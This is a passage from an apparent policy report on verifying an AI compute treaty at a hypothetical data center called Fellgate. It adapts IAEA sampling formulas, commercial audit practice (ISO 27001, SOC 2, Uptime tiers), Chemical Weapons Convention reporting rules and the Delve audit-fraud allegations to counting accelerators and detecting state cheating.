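Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They cannot measure every container in a large store, so they use this formula to decide how many to measure. N is the number of similar items, such as drums or fuel assemblies, and β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion. The value of d comes from the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make a bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium.

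The calculation assumes that a cheat would falsify as few items as possible, since fewer false items are harder to find. In a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a cheat could get enough for a bomb by emptying four cans, and inspectors would have to test 528 cans for a 95% chance of detection. If each can held 200 grams, the cheat would have to empty 40, and inspectors would have to test only 73.

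Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, checked the approximate formula for the IAEA, where both worked. An exact calculation gives the same sample size, or at most three items fewer, in every case that matters for safeguards. They suggest using the exact calculation where tests are expensive.

The IAEA's sampling plans treat every item in a group as holding the same amount of material, although real containers vary. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines how this variation affects sample sizes. An AI inspectorate would have the advantage of more uniform items. Fellgate's servers, for example, hold exactly eight accelerators each. But if a site mixed old chips with much faster new ones, inspectors would have to put each generation in a separate group, because a cheat would take the fast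 ones.

Inspectors would also need a trustworthy list of hardware to sample from. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a hardware inventory report modeled on the itemized lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. Companies would report the chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems at each data center to a central body, which would keep the reports confidential. Krawec rates the idea hard to carry out at present because no such body exists. Compiling the list should be easier, since the cloud company at Fellgate must already know which servers it has.

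### When the inspector misjudges a server

The formula gives the chance that a misdeclared server is in the sample. This equals the chance of detection only if inspectors judge every server correctly. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) separates the probability that the inspector selects a falsified item from the probability that the measurement then reveals it. The paper estimates the combined result by simulating whole inspections many times.

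If an inspector at Fellgate recognized an empty or fake server only half the time, testing the sample of 295 would detect the missing 1,000 accelerators about 77% of the time instead of 95%. A larger sample would not help if the host's fakes fooled every inspector. Looking at the front of a rack would therefore be a poor test. Inspectors could instead open the case and check that it holds eight chips, or give the chips a calculation that only working accelerators could finish in time.

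A host could also falsify every item slightly. IAEA inspectors compare the reported and measured value of each item and investigate if the difference passes a threshold, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. Small falsifications could all stay below that threshold, so the paper examines adding a second test of the differences across the whole group.

An accelerator is either present or missing, but a host could understate the length of every computing job by 5%, and each entry might still look right. Over a month, the unreported time would equal the work of 5,000 accelerators. Inspectors who check job records should therefore compare the totals as well as the individual jobs.

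### Setting the time for an audit

Certification firms decide how many days to spend on an ISO/IEC 27001 audit before they decide what to sample. The rules on audit time are in a binding annex to ISO/IEC 27006-1. The firm counts the people working within the scope, looks up the corresponding number of auditor-days in a table and adjusts it for complexity. In the 2015 edition, an organization with 100 people started at 12 auditor-days for its first audit, and one with 1,000 started at 18.5. Yearly surveillance visits take about a third as long as the first audit, and renewal takes about two-thirds.

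These tables stop a firm from winning clients by offering a two-day audit. They suit a standard about how people manage information, but they would be a poor guide to the time needed to count hardware. If Fellgate employed 150 people, the table would give the same starting figure for audit time whether the halls held 100,000 accelerators or none.

IAEA limits on inspection effort depend on the amount of material instead. A reactor or a sealed store can receive up to 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of the quantity, in a unit that weights different materials, or 450 if that is greater. Above 450 person-days, the limit doubles when the amount of material quadruples.

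The limits protect the host from endless visits, and an AI treaty could tie a similar limit to the number of accelerators. Four counts a year at Fellgate, each large enough to catch the removal of 1,000 accelerators, would take about 49 person-days, just under the limit for a single reactor.

### Visiting ten sites out of a hundred

Many organizations have more sites than an auditor can visit. The usual rule comes from MD 1, in which the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2023) told certification firms how to audit one management system across many sites. A new organization replaced IAF as the world association of accreditation bodies on 1 January 2026, according to Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). Firms still apply MD 1, as in the *Information sheet on the certification of organisations with multiple sites* (2026),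 which the German certification firm GUTcert updated in March.

For a first audit, the firm must visit at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. An organization with 100 similar sites would get 10 visits, then six in each yearly surveillance audit, and 10 again at renewal, or eight if its record was good. The firm must also audit the central office each time. For information security, the site-sampling clause in ISO/IEC 27006-1 takes precedence wherever it is more specific.

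If one of the 100 sites is bad, 10 random visits have a 10% chance of finding it. The actual chance may be lower, because only a quarter of the sample has to be random. The firm picks the other sites for variety, taking account of size, complaints and earlier results. If it picked seven good sites this way, the three random visits would have about a 3% chance of finding the bad one. The share of sites visited also shrinks as organizations grow. An auditor has to visit only 42 of a bank's 1,700 branches, so even purely random selection would have a 2.5% chance of including a single bad branch.

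IAF chose the square root because it wanted audits that give adequate confidence and are also "practical and feasible in economic and operative terms"; it did not derive the rule from a level of confidence. The rule is defensible because of the conditions attached to it. The sites must do very similar work under one management system, and the central office must have the authority to make any site correct a fault. When an auditor finds a nonconformity at one site, the organization must check whether others share it, and the audit firm must visit more sites until it is satisfied. A major nonconformity at any site blocks the certificate for all of them, and the organization may not avoid this by dropping that site from the scope.

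A state's AI data centers would not meet those conditions. Rival companies run them, and some sites train models while others serve finished ones to customers. MD 1 forbids treating independent organizations as a single client just because another organization has grouped them. Where sites are too different to sample, the firm must visit all of them in the first audit and at each renewal, and 30% of them in each yearly surveillance audit in between. These requirements would be a better starting point for a treaty. The rule against dropping a bad site would also carry over well, because it would stop a host from withdrawing Fellgate from its declaration after inspectors had found a problem there.

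Inspectors would also have to agree on what counts as one site. European Accreditation's *Question 42.6 IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation* describes a certification firm that merged small sites before counting them. The client had 26 sites with five employees each, which requires six visits. Merging them into nine would have reduced that to three. A government could do the same by declaring a campus of eight buildings to be one facility, so the treaty should define a site by its accelerators or its power supply.

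Choosing sites by risk could also work better than using a square-root rule. Inspectors could visit every site with more than, say, 10,000 accelerators each year, visit a random sample of the smaller ones, and use cameras and seals at the rest.

### A year of records and a day on site

A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor samples from the whole observation period. For a period from January to December, a sample of 25 visitor entries might include two from each month plus one extra. Such a sample can show that escorts stopped during the summer holidays, which a visit in December would not. The length of the period also limits what the auditor can test. If Fellgate tests its disaster plan each October, an audit covering January to March has no test to examine.

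An audit period may end months before a customer reads the report. Management often covers the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not check it. Under a treaty, the host could act freely during such a gap, so the audit periods would have to follow each other without a break.

Records cover every day, but the host keeps them and could falsify them. A visit gives inspectors direct evidence about a single day. Suppose the government moved 625 servers out of Fellgate for 30 days. One visit on a random day of the year would have about an 8% chance of falling within that period, and at least one of 12 random visits would do so about 64% of the time. For a 90-day absence, the figures are 25% and 97%. Since a large training run takes months, monthly visits would have a good chance of detecting the removal of accelerators for one.

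The IAEA combines records with surprise visits at some plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator regularly files its operating data in a "mailbox", and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the plant with the latest entry. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them. Fellgate could file its server inventory in a similar mailbox every day. To protect the developer's plans, it could file only a hash of the inventory and show inspectors the inventory itself when they came.

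### How much warning to give

Commercial auditors agree on dates with the client weeks ahead. They need managers to be available, and they expect to find most problems in existing records. Under MD 1, even a certification firm that picks its sites late must leave the client adequate time to prepare.

A host that wanted to cheat would use the notice period to hide the evidence. If Fellgate's operator needed three days to bring back the 625 servers and reconnect them, a week's notice would make the 12 visits worthless, but with one day's notice the inspectors would find empty racks.

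For routine nuclear inspections, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. It may carry out some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice. Where a state has accepted an additional protocol, which widens the agency's access, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

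Enrichment plants are the closest match to AI halls, because the room inspectors need to see contains a technical secret that the host may legitimately protect. At some of these plants, IAEA inspectors have a right to limited visits to the centrifuge halls at short notice. The parties agree beforehand on what inspectors may do there, such as looking around, measuring radiation, taking samples and checking seals. At Fellgate, inspectors could be allowed to count servers, open those that the draw selects and check the seals on network taps. With these activities agreed beforehand, the host would know what to cover and would need little time to prepare.

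The IAEA also inspects two or more facilities at once, or within a short time of each other, so that a state can't move material between them to have it counted twice. Accelerators are easier to move than plutonium, but inspectors can prevent double counting by recording serial numbers. If the host could forge serial numbers, inspectors would need to count at several sites on the same day.

Short notice helps much less in finding out what the chips compute. That calls for devices that record continuously, such as the network taps.

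### Testing a building before and after it opens

A data-center operator's records can show how the power system behaved in the past, but a customer may want to know how it would behave during a failure that has not happened. Uptime Institute tests this on the building itself as part of its tier certification. The certification has three stages, and an owner must pass each one before starting the next.

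In the first stage, engineers review the design documents. For Tier III, every component and path that carries power or cooling must be removable for planned maintenance without affecting the computers (Uptime Institute, 2020). If a site needs two generators to carry its full load, for example, it must have at least three. The engineers trace each path on the drawings and look for any single part whose removal would cut off a server hall.

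Drawings do not show whether the builders followed them. Uptime Institute says that a data center project usually involves more than 50 disciplines, and that cost-cutting changes during construction can undermine the design. So in the second stage, the team visits the finished building and watches live demonstrations. Technicians run the systems under load from real servers or from load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers would. They then take equipment such as a generator, chiller or power path out of service, and the team checks that the rest still carries the load. According to an account in Uptime Institute's journal, the demonstrations at one site took a very intensive working week and let the operations staff see how the systems reacted to different failures.

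The third stage covers how people run the site, including staffing, training and maintenance, because a well-designed building can still fail if a technician closes the wrong valve.

Under Uptime Institute's terms, the award for a finished facility lasts until the owner modifies the facility, for example by changing its capacity components. This sensible rule for when to test again would also suit a treaty. A demonstration of Fellgate's power system would stay useful for years if the owner added nothing, but it would need to be repeated if the owner installed a new generator or transformer.

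### What live tests could show at an AI site

Load banks contain no customer data, so a test that uses them exposes nothing about anyone's models. The most useful result for an inspector would be the largest computer load that the building can power and cool. Fellgate's 12,500 servers, at 10 kilowatts each, would draw 125 megawatts. If the test showed that the building could support 150 megawatts of computers, and ordinary customers used 10, the remaining 15 megawatts would be enough for 1,500 undeclared servers with 12,000 accelerators.

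This gives only a loose ceiling. Operators build spare capacity for growth and breakdowns, so 15 unused megawatts are no evidence of cheating. The host could also fit more servers by running them below full power. The result would be much stronger at a site with almost no spare capacity.

Inspectors could also ask the host to run an agreed calculation on all the declared accelerators at once, which should raise total power to about 125 megawatts. If the host had emptied 125 servers, the total would fall short by only 1%, which might be within the normal variation between servers. Baker and colleagues' working paper lists predicting a cluster's power use from its workload as an open research problem. Checking each chip's answer would be more precise than measuring power. Each accelerator would get its own piece of the calculation and a short deadline, and the inspectors would count the correct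 answers. They would also have to check the cables, in case accelerators at another site were doing some of the work.

The opposite test would be to switch off the declared servers and see what still drew power. If 625 hidden servers kept running, they would add 6.25 megawatts to the ordinary customers' 10, and the host would have trouble explaining the extra load. A host with any warning would switch off the hidden servers too, but that would at least interrupt the hidden work. Inspectors could then search the power records for other times when the declared servers were idle but the load stayed high.

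The cost to the host depends mostly on how long its accelerators are out of normal use. Testing all 100,000 accelerators for an hour would use 100,000 chip-hours, or 0.14% of what they supply in a month. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $200,000. Testing them for a full day would use 3.3% of the monthly supply. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so an interruption would lose them the work done since the last save and the time it takes to restart. Switching servers off is worse than running a test on them, because some fail to come back on. Before interrupting servers that answer the public's requests, the cloud company would have to move that work elsewhere.

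Testing one hall at a time would reduce disruption, but the host might move accelerators from hall to hall ahead of the inspectors. Sealing each hall after it is tested would help.

Taking power equipment out of service is the riskiest test at a working site. If Fellgate's backup path failed during the demonstration, customers unconnected to the treaty would lose service. Operators therefore prefer to hold such demonstrations before customers move in, and a treaty should require the same timing at new sites. Inspectors could review the drawings, watch the load-bank test and record the building's maximum capacity while the halls were empty and held no secrets. At an existing site like Fellgate, they could take their readings during maintenance the owner had already planned.

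## Reporting findings and protecting the record

Most parties to an AI treaty would never see Fellgate. They would rely on the inspectors' report, which the host would want to contain as little as possible. The commercial schemes handle a similar conflict by producing two reports from one audit, a detailed one for a few readers and a short one for many.

### What each scheme discloses

The accounting firm limits who may use a SOC 2 report, the detailed document in the accountants' scheme. QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025), which covers an Illinois software company, is restricted to the company, its customers and prospective customers, business partners, the accountants who serve them, and regulators. These users must know enough about the system and the limits of its controls to understand the report.

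That restriction guards against misunderstanding more than against leaks. Contracts keep the reports secret, and the audited company can waive that secrecy. Amazon's cloud company, for example, requires a nondisclosure agreement before it shares a SOC 2 report. ANS marked its report "Commercial in Confidence" and then posted it on its website, and QuesTek posted a report that describes its own security failures. A company that publishes its own report risks mainly its own secrets, but a treaty report on Fellgate would reveal the host's secrets to other states.

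A company that wants a report it can share with the public can order a SOC 3 report. According to AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 3 Report* (2023), this type of report contains management's assertion, the boundaries of the system, the main commitments to customers and the auditor's report. It leaves out the individual tests and their results.

| Scheme | Short document | Detailed document | Who normally gets the detail |
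|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | SOC 3 report, if the company orders one | SOC 2 report | Customers and others who know the system |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certificate | Audit report, including nonconformities | The client, and the accreditation body when it checks the firm |
| PCI DSS | Attestation of Compliance, signed by the company and the QSA | Report on Compliance, with a finding on each requirement | The company's bank or the card brands |
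| Uptime tier certification | Award naming the site and its tier | Engineers' findings | The owner |

The short documents differ in how much they commit anyone to. A PCI Attestation of Compliance shows which groups of requirements the company met and, if it failed any, the date by which it expects to comply. An ISO certificate gives little beyond the scope and dates. EY CertifyPoint, a certification firm, notes in the small print of one certificate that the audit relied on samples, so the certificate gives no assurance about the organization's performance.

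### Opinions, exceptions and replies

A SOC 2 auditor can give four kinds of opinion. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the description is fair and the controls worked in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the same "except for" a stated problem. PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an American standard for audits of listed companies, uses the same wording. An adverse opinion means the problems are so widespread that the description or the controls fail as a whole. An auditor who could not get enough evidence disclaims an opinion, and AICPA's guide to SOC 2 includes a model report for this.

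An exception does not automatically change the auditor's opinion, but QuesTek's exceptions did. The company had promised to fix security weaknesses within set deadlines. During the three-month audit period, it missed the deadline for all 24 high-risk weaknesses that the auditor sampled from its monthly scans, and for all three from a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the system. The auditor decided that the company had failed four criteria and qualified the opinion. Those two failures appear ten times in the list of tests because each bears on several criteria, so a count of exceptions would be misleading.

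Management's replies come at the end of the report. On the scans, QuesTek admitted that it had not requested the changes needed to fix the weaknesses a contractor had reported. On the penetration test, it argued that its staff leave a ticket open after a repair to watch for new faults, so a late closing date may not mean a late repair. That could be true, but the auditor did not test the replies and gives no opinion on them.

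At Fellgate, inspectors should attach the host's reply to their report but mark which parts of the reply they have checked. The host should also have a few days to produce evidence before the report goes out.

ISO audits require the audited company to correct the problems that auditors find. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and the audit firm must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the firm can accept a plan for correcting it and check the result at the next visit. If the firm cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of a first audit, it must repeat the main part of that audit.

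A treaty could set similar deadlines for fixing a broken camera or correcting an inaccurate inventory, but they would not work for missing accelerators. If the host removed 5,000 chips for four months and returned them on the day of the deadline, the inventory would be right again, but the chips might already have trained a prohibited model.

### One audit for many customers

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, does not tell customers where its data centers are. It does not let them tour the buildings either, because each one hosts many customers and a tour would expose all of them to an outsider with physical access. Instead, an independent auditor checks the controls, and AWS shares the results with customers.

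AWS's *SOC* names Ernst & Young as the auditor. AWS publishes SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports twice a year, each covering the previous 12 months. The spring 2026 reports cover 188 services. Across all its audit programs, outside auditors check AWS on more than 2,600 requirements a year. They may interview staff, watch camera feeds and examine the devices that control the doors.

AWS was already restricting data-center visits in 2012, when its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said that he needed a vice-president's permission to visit one himself and that "tours are not instructive" (The Register, *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres*, 2012). He had an obvious interest in discouraging tours, but he was largely right. A tour shows a visitor the fence and the badge reader, not the year of badge entries that an auditor can examine.

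Sharing inspection reports would also avoid many visits under a treaty. If 30 states each inspected Fellgate four times a year, the host would receive 120 visits. A shared inspectorate could make four visits and report to all 30 states.

AWS's customers rely on its audit reports for convenience, but they can't choose the question, pick the sample or re-examine the evidence, and they have to accept the auditor's judgment about which exceptions matter. They also learn about problems late, since the reports usually appear nine to ten weeks after the audit period ends. By mid-November, a customer with the spring report is relying on tests of a period that ended seven and a half months earlier, plus AWS's monthly bridge letter.

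Customers who get the full SOC 2 report can judge the auditor's tests, which a SOC 3 omits. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) suggests looking for vague descriptions of the procedures and heavy reliance on interviews, both signs of weak work. The advice is sensible, though KPMG sells these audits and has an interest in criticizing cheaper rivals. According to Mondaq, people who manage American employee benefit plans may breach their duty of prudence if they collect a SOC 2 report without evaluating it. Other customers, including many banks, negotiate their own audit rights.

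States that received only a conclusion about Fellgate would be in the same position as readers of a SOC 3 report. That might satisfy a small country without a large AI industry, but the host's main rival would want some way to have the evidence re-examined.

### Who keeps the work papers

In a commercial audit, the evidence is in the work papers, the auditor's record of what it examined and found. The accounting firm owns them, even though the client paid for the audit and most of the information came from the client. The client can ask for copies, but the firm can usually refuse. The client's customers normally have no right to them.

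In the United States, regulators, courts and peer reviewers can demand an audit firm's work papers. Getting them from another country is harder, as American regulators found during their long dispute with China over access to audit papers there.

How long auditors keep their papers depends on the scheme. American firms must keep the papers from audits of listed companies for seven years. SOC 2 has no fixed period, and a firm should keep its papers for as long as its practice and the law require. A QSA company must keep its papers for at least three years and give them to the card industry's council on request. ISO certification firms keep client records for the current three-year cycle and one more.

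Treaty inspectors should not own their papers in the same way. If a team took home its notes on Fellgate's network layout, the host would have no control over who read them. The papers could instead stay at Fellgate in a container sealed by both sides, while the inspectorate kept only hashes of the files. The treaty could make a missing or altered file grounds for a new inspection.

The retention period is a compromise between verification and secrecy. A whistleblower might allege a secret training run years after it happened, and old records could then confirm or refute the claim. But the longer a rival can study stored records, the more it may learn from them as software improves. A reasonable starting point would be ten years for files that stay with the host and a much shorter period for anything that leaves.

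### Short findings and confidential detail

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives a few officials more detail about routine inspections than it gives its members generally. After a routine inspection, the team writes a confidential factual report containing only what bears on compliance. The report goes first to the inspected state, which can attach comments, and then to the Director-General of the OPCW. Other members receive general reports on verification results, so they learn less about any particular plant than a SOC 3 reader learns about a cloud company. The final report of a challenge inspection, however, would go to every member.

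The convention's Confidentiality Annex also requires inspectors to remove as little confidential information as possible, and a facility's agreement can allow sensitive documents to be stored on site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and a commission settles disputes between states over breaches.

An AI treaty could copy most of this, but it would need different rules on who can read the detailed findings. A company can refuse to show its SOC 2 report to a competitor. If the United States and China both joined an AI treaty, however, each would be too suspicious of the other to accept a report that only neutral officials could read in full. The treaty could let a few named experts from each party read the detailed report in a secure room without taking copies. If they doubted a result, they could ask the inspectorate to repeat a specific test.

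### Daley's feedback loop

Even this arrangement may reveal too much. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that each gain in assurance can expose strategically valuable information. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He thinks three familiar problems would make one another worse.

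The access inspectors need to verify compliance also reveals secrets. Inspectors who check whether a run stayed below a limit could learn how fast a state can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis, including by AI, makes this worse because it can extract more from harmless-looking data. And no instrument can determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. Daley's example is the test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, both political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate.

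At Fellgate, the loop might start when the host releases only daily power totals, which cannot rule out a small hidden job. Treaty opponents in the inspecting country's legislature would call that proof that nobody could verify the agreement, so their government would ask for hourly readings. The host would see the request as spying and offer even less.

Daley proposes that any monitoring channel should have "filterability", meaning that the host can check what the channel collected, kept and passed on, and that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else. A two-level report is only a crude filter by that standard, since the inspectors still see the detail. He also wants the parties to test claims about possible evasion jointly. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it, and says that whether filterability can work against a state is still conjecture.

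The best argument for imperfect verification is that refusing to verify is also risky. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Without verification, governments must guess what a rival is doing, and they tend to plan for the worst. An agreement could therefore be worth having if its verification would catch a large violation most of the time, even if it might miss a small one.

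Checks also differ in how much they expose. Counting Fellgate's accelerators reveals a number that a rival's intelligence service has probably already estimated, while job records reveal research plans. Daley's loop seems a serious threat to an agreement about what chips compute, though much less of one to an agreement about how many chips there are. Setting the detection target beforehand, such as a 95% chance of detecting 5,000 missing accelerators, would also make it harder for opponents to raise the standard later.

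Technology might eventually reduce the problem for computing as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes chips that can run code both sides have reviewed, using data each side keeps private, and reveal only the result. The board doubts that the current version would withstand every state's capabilities. Expert estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could use range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never.

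### Who decides that an exception is a violation

Auditors report departures from a standard, and someone else decides the consequences. A customer may cancel a contract, a card brand may fine a company, and a certification firm may suspend a certificate. Panda and McKeon describe a similar division of roles in arms control, where the parties judge whether what they have observed is consistent with their agreement.

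Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General first asks the inspected state to clear up any doubts. If doubts remain, the case goes to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states and needs a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. The treaty's members can restrict a violator's rights and, in grave cases, take the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

Without such a council, two states can only try to persuade each other. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, no outside body could settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

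Agreeing on thresholds in advance, as Daley recommends for significant breaches, would reduce disputes. At Fellgate, the host might have ten days to correct a discrepancy of fewer than 100 accelerators. A larger unexplained gap would trigger a second visit within 48 hours. A gap of 5,000, or refusal of the second visit, would count as a breach unless the host could show otherwise. The treaty body would also apply these limits to the total across all of a state's sites.

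Reporting speed matters as much as the threshold. Daley points out that detecting a prohibited run comes too late to serve as a warning if the developer has already trained and copied the model. QuesTek's auditor signed its report nearly five months after the audit period ended. Chemical inspectors must give the host their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing, which would be a better deadline for Fellgate.

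### A finding for Fellgate

A short finding for all the parties might read like this:

> From 9 to 12 March, eight inspectors visited every hall at Fellgate and examined door, delivery and power records for 1 December to 28 February. They opened 295 servers, drawn at random from the 12,500 the host had declared, and ran a test calculation on each. If 1,000 or more of the declared accelerators had been missing, this sample would have had about a 95% chance of including an affected server. Two servers held six accelerators each instead of eight. The cloud company produced the four missing accelerators from its repair room, and their serial numbers matched the inventory. One loading-dock door had no badge entries for 31 hours on 2 and 3 February, and the camera there recorded nothing. The building's owner blamed a software update, which the inspectors could not confirm. They found no accelerators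 in the ordinary customers' halls. The host withheld the developer's job records and supplied total chip-hours by declared purpose instead, so the inspectors reach no conclusion on what the accelerators computed. They do not judge whether any exception violates the agreement.

The detailed report would add the list of sampled servers, the exact door and the hourly power readings, and only the named experts would read it.

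A SOC 2 auditor might list the gap at the loading dock as one exception and still give a clean opinion. For a treaty inspector, it is the most important part of the finding, because trucks could have taken servers away that night and returned them before the March count. The experts could check the power readings for the five weeks in between, since removing 625 servers would have lowered the site's load by about 6 megawatts. A level load would make the owner's explanation easier to believe, though the host could have run other equipment to replace the missing load.

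## How audits fail and how the failure shows

The inspectors at Fellgate could not explain the 31 hours missing from the loading-dock records, but they reported the gap, so their readers knew about it. An audit does more harm when it leaves readers believing something false. That can happen in three ways:

- The auditor is careless, or is "captured", meaning too dependent on the client's goodwill to report bad news.
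- The client deceives an auditor who does the work properly.
- The audit is sound but answers a narrower question than the reader supposes.

### The Delve allegations

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. It promised customers results in days instead of months, and in July 2025 it raised $32 million. That December, a few hundred customers received an email claiming that Delve had left their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Someone who worked for one of those customers compared notes with people at others and published their findings in March 2026 under a pseudonym.

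DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that the supposedly American audit firms were mostly Indian firms that signed whatever they received. Customers allegedly got ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical apart from the customer's name, logo and signature. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that the reports contained the same typing error, though it treats many of the allegations as fact.

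Delve denies the allegations. It said that it does not issue audit reports, that independent auditors take the data they need from its platform, and that customers choose their own auditor. On 3 April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack" and a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and out-of-context screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*.

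Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust. According to a timeline posted by Infinity Compliance, Delve's chief executive apologized on 4 April for operational gaps during a period of fast growth and offered customers new auditors and free repeat audits. He did not admit that anyone had fabricated evidence.

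The allegations have also reached a court. In late March, hackers planted malware in LiteLLM, a widely used software library whose maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. The malware affected several companies, including Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) traces the theft of its contractors' personal information to the malware. Two plaintiffs have sued Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker in federal court in Texas. In a complaint amended on 5 April, they claim that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. ComplianceHub.Wiki stressed that month that the claims were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable.

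The events so far show that a backer and some customers lost confidence in Delve, but not that the reports were false. The malware could have reached LiteLLM even if its audits had been flawless.

The comparison of the reports is the strongest evidence against Delve, and others can repeat it because the leaked files are public. Some similarity would be innocent, since auditors use standard wording for their opinions and companies that buy the same software may well run the same controls. But two companies should not have the same system descriptions, risks and test results. If the 493 reports matched in those parts too, it is hard to see how an auditor could have examined each company separately.

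The low price was another warning sign. DeepDelver's employer negotiated it down from $15,000 to $6,000, which also covered ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. If Delve had spent the whole $6,000 on that test, it would have paid $30 an hour and had nothing left for the two audits. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were also paid too little to do the work.

### What AICPA told its reviewers

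In May 2026, the AICPA responded to the wider problem of hurried SOC 2 audits with new guidance for the accountants who review other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* does not mention Delve. It quotes Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, who thinks some firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms and too little on their own judgment.

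Reviewers now learn that reading one SOC 2 report is often not enough, because a copied report can look fine by itself. They should ask which platforms the audit firm uses and whether it could have done the work in the time it took. If the timeline looks implausible, they may select several audits, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

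If a firm does not tailor an audit to its client, the audit counts as "nonconforming" and the firm is more likely to get a poor grade. The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or pay an outsider to review finished audits. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact review teams before they examined firms with SOC 2 clients. In some cases, a specialist rechecks the reviewer's conclusion.

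The guidance's sample of five reports is large enough to reveal mass production from a template, but it would probably miss a firm that faked only one audit in 50. If 493 of 494 reports were near copies, any five would include at least four of them. If one of 50 reports were fake, a random sample of five would include it only 10% of the time.

A treaty inspectorate could use the same comparison of reports almost unchanged, and would need it more. DeepDelver's case depends on a leak that let outsiders compare hundreds of confidential reports. Under the reporting rules proposed for Fellgate, no outsider could do that, and a whistleblower who tried might go to prison for revealing state secrets. The inspectorate would therefore need its own staff to compare reports across sites, teams and years.

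They should also look for implausible timelines. Checking the sample of 295 servers would take two inspectors about six working days, so a pair that reported finishing in one day either had help or skipped some servers. They should also look for teams that report far more violations than others do at similar sites, since an inspector may want to please a home government that hopes for a violation.

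### When the client deceives the auditor

In the Delve affair, the clearest admission of untrue documents comes from the accuser, DeepDelver, who writes that Delve's ready-made policies described safeguards the customer did not have, and that the customer adopted them anyway because nobody had time to rewrite them. Nobody at the customer had planned a fraud, but an honest auditor would still have had to notice that the policies were false.

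AT-C 205, the AICPA's standard for examinations, gives SOC 2 auditors some responsibility for catching fraud. They must consider the risk that fraud has distorted management's claims, ask suitable people whether they know of any, and look into unexpected patterns in the evidence. They must reach reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but less than certainty.

DeepDelver quotes a stronger-sounding passage from a related standard, AT-C 315, which requires auditors to design their work to detect "both intentional and unintentional" failures to comply. But AT-C 315 covers examinations of compliance with specified laws, contracts or rules. Accountants perform SOC 2 audits under the general standard, so AT-C 315 is a questionable guide to them.

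The PCAOB's AS 2401, the standard on fraud in audits of listed American companies, warns that even a well-performed audit may miss a fraud, because people forge documents and collude, and auditors are not trained to authenticate documents. An auditor should neither assume that managers are dishonest nor take their honesty for granted.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how a financial audit can fail. In June 2020, the company conceded that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in accounts in Asia, probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for the company, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. Both accounts could be right, since a skilled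 fraud can exploit a skipped check. Asking the bank directly would probably have exposed this one earlier.

AS 2401 lists three conditions that are usually present when people commit fraud: a reason to do it, an opportunity, and a way to justify it to themselves. A state that wanted to hide a training run would meet all three. It might gain a military advantage, it controls the building, and its officials could regard the deception as a patriotic duty. An auditor who finds these conditions together seeks more persuasive evidence. A treaty inspector would have to seek such evidence from the start at every site, including those of honest states, and the treaty should explain this so that nobody takes it as an accusation.

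Fellgate also has no domestic equivalent of the Singapore bank, because one government could instruct all three companies there. Staff could hardly contradict the official account with a government escort in the interview room. The most valuable evidence would therefore come from abroad. It could include the chip maker's shipping records, repair claims sent to a foreign manufacturer, and satellite images of the cooling equipment.

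### Payment-card certificates and what they missed

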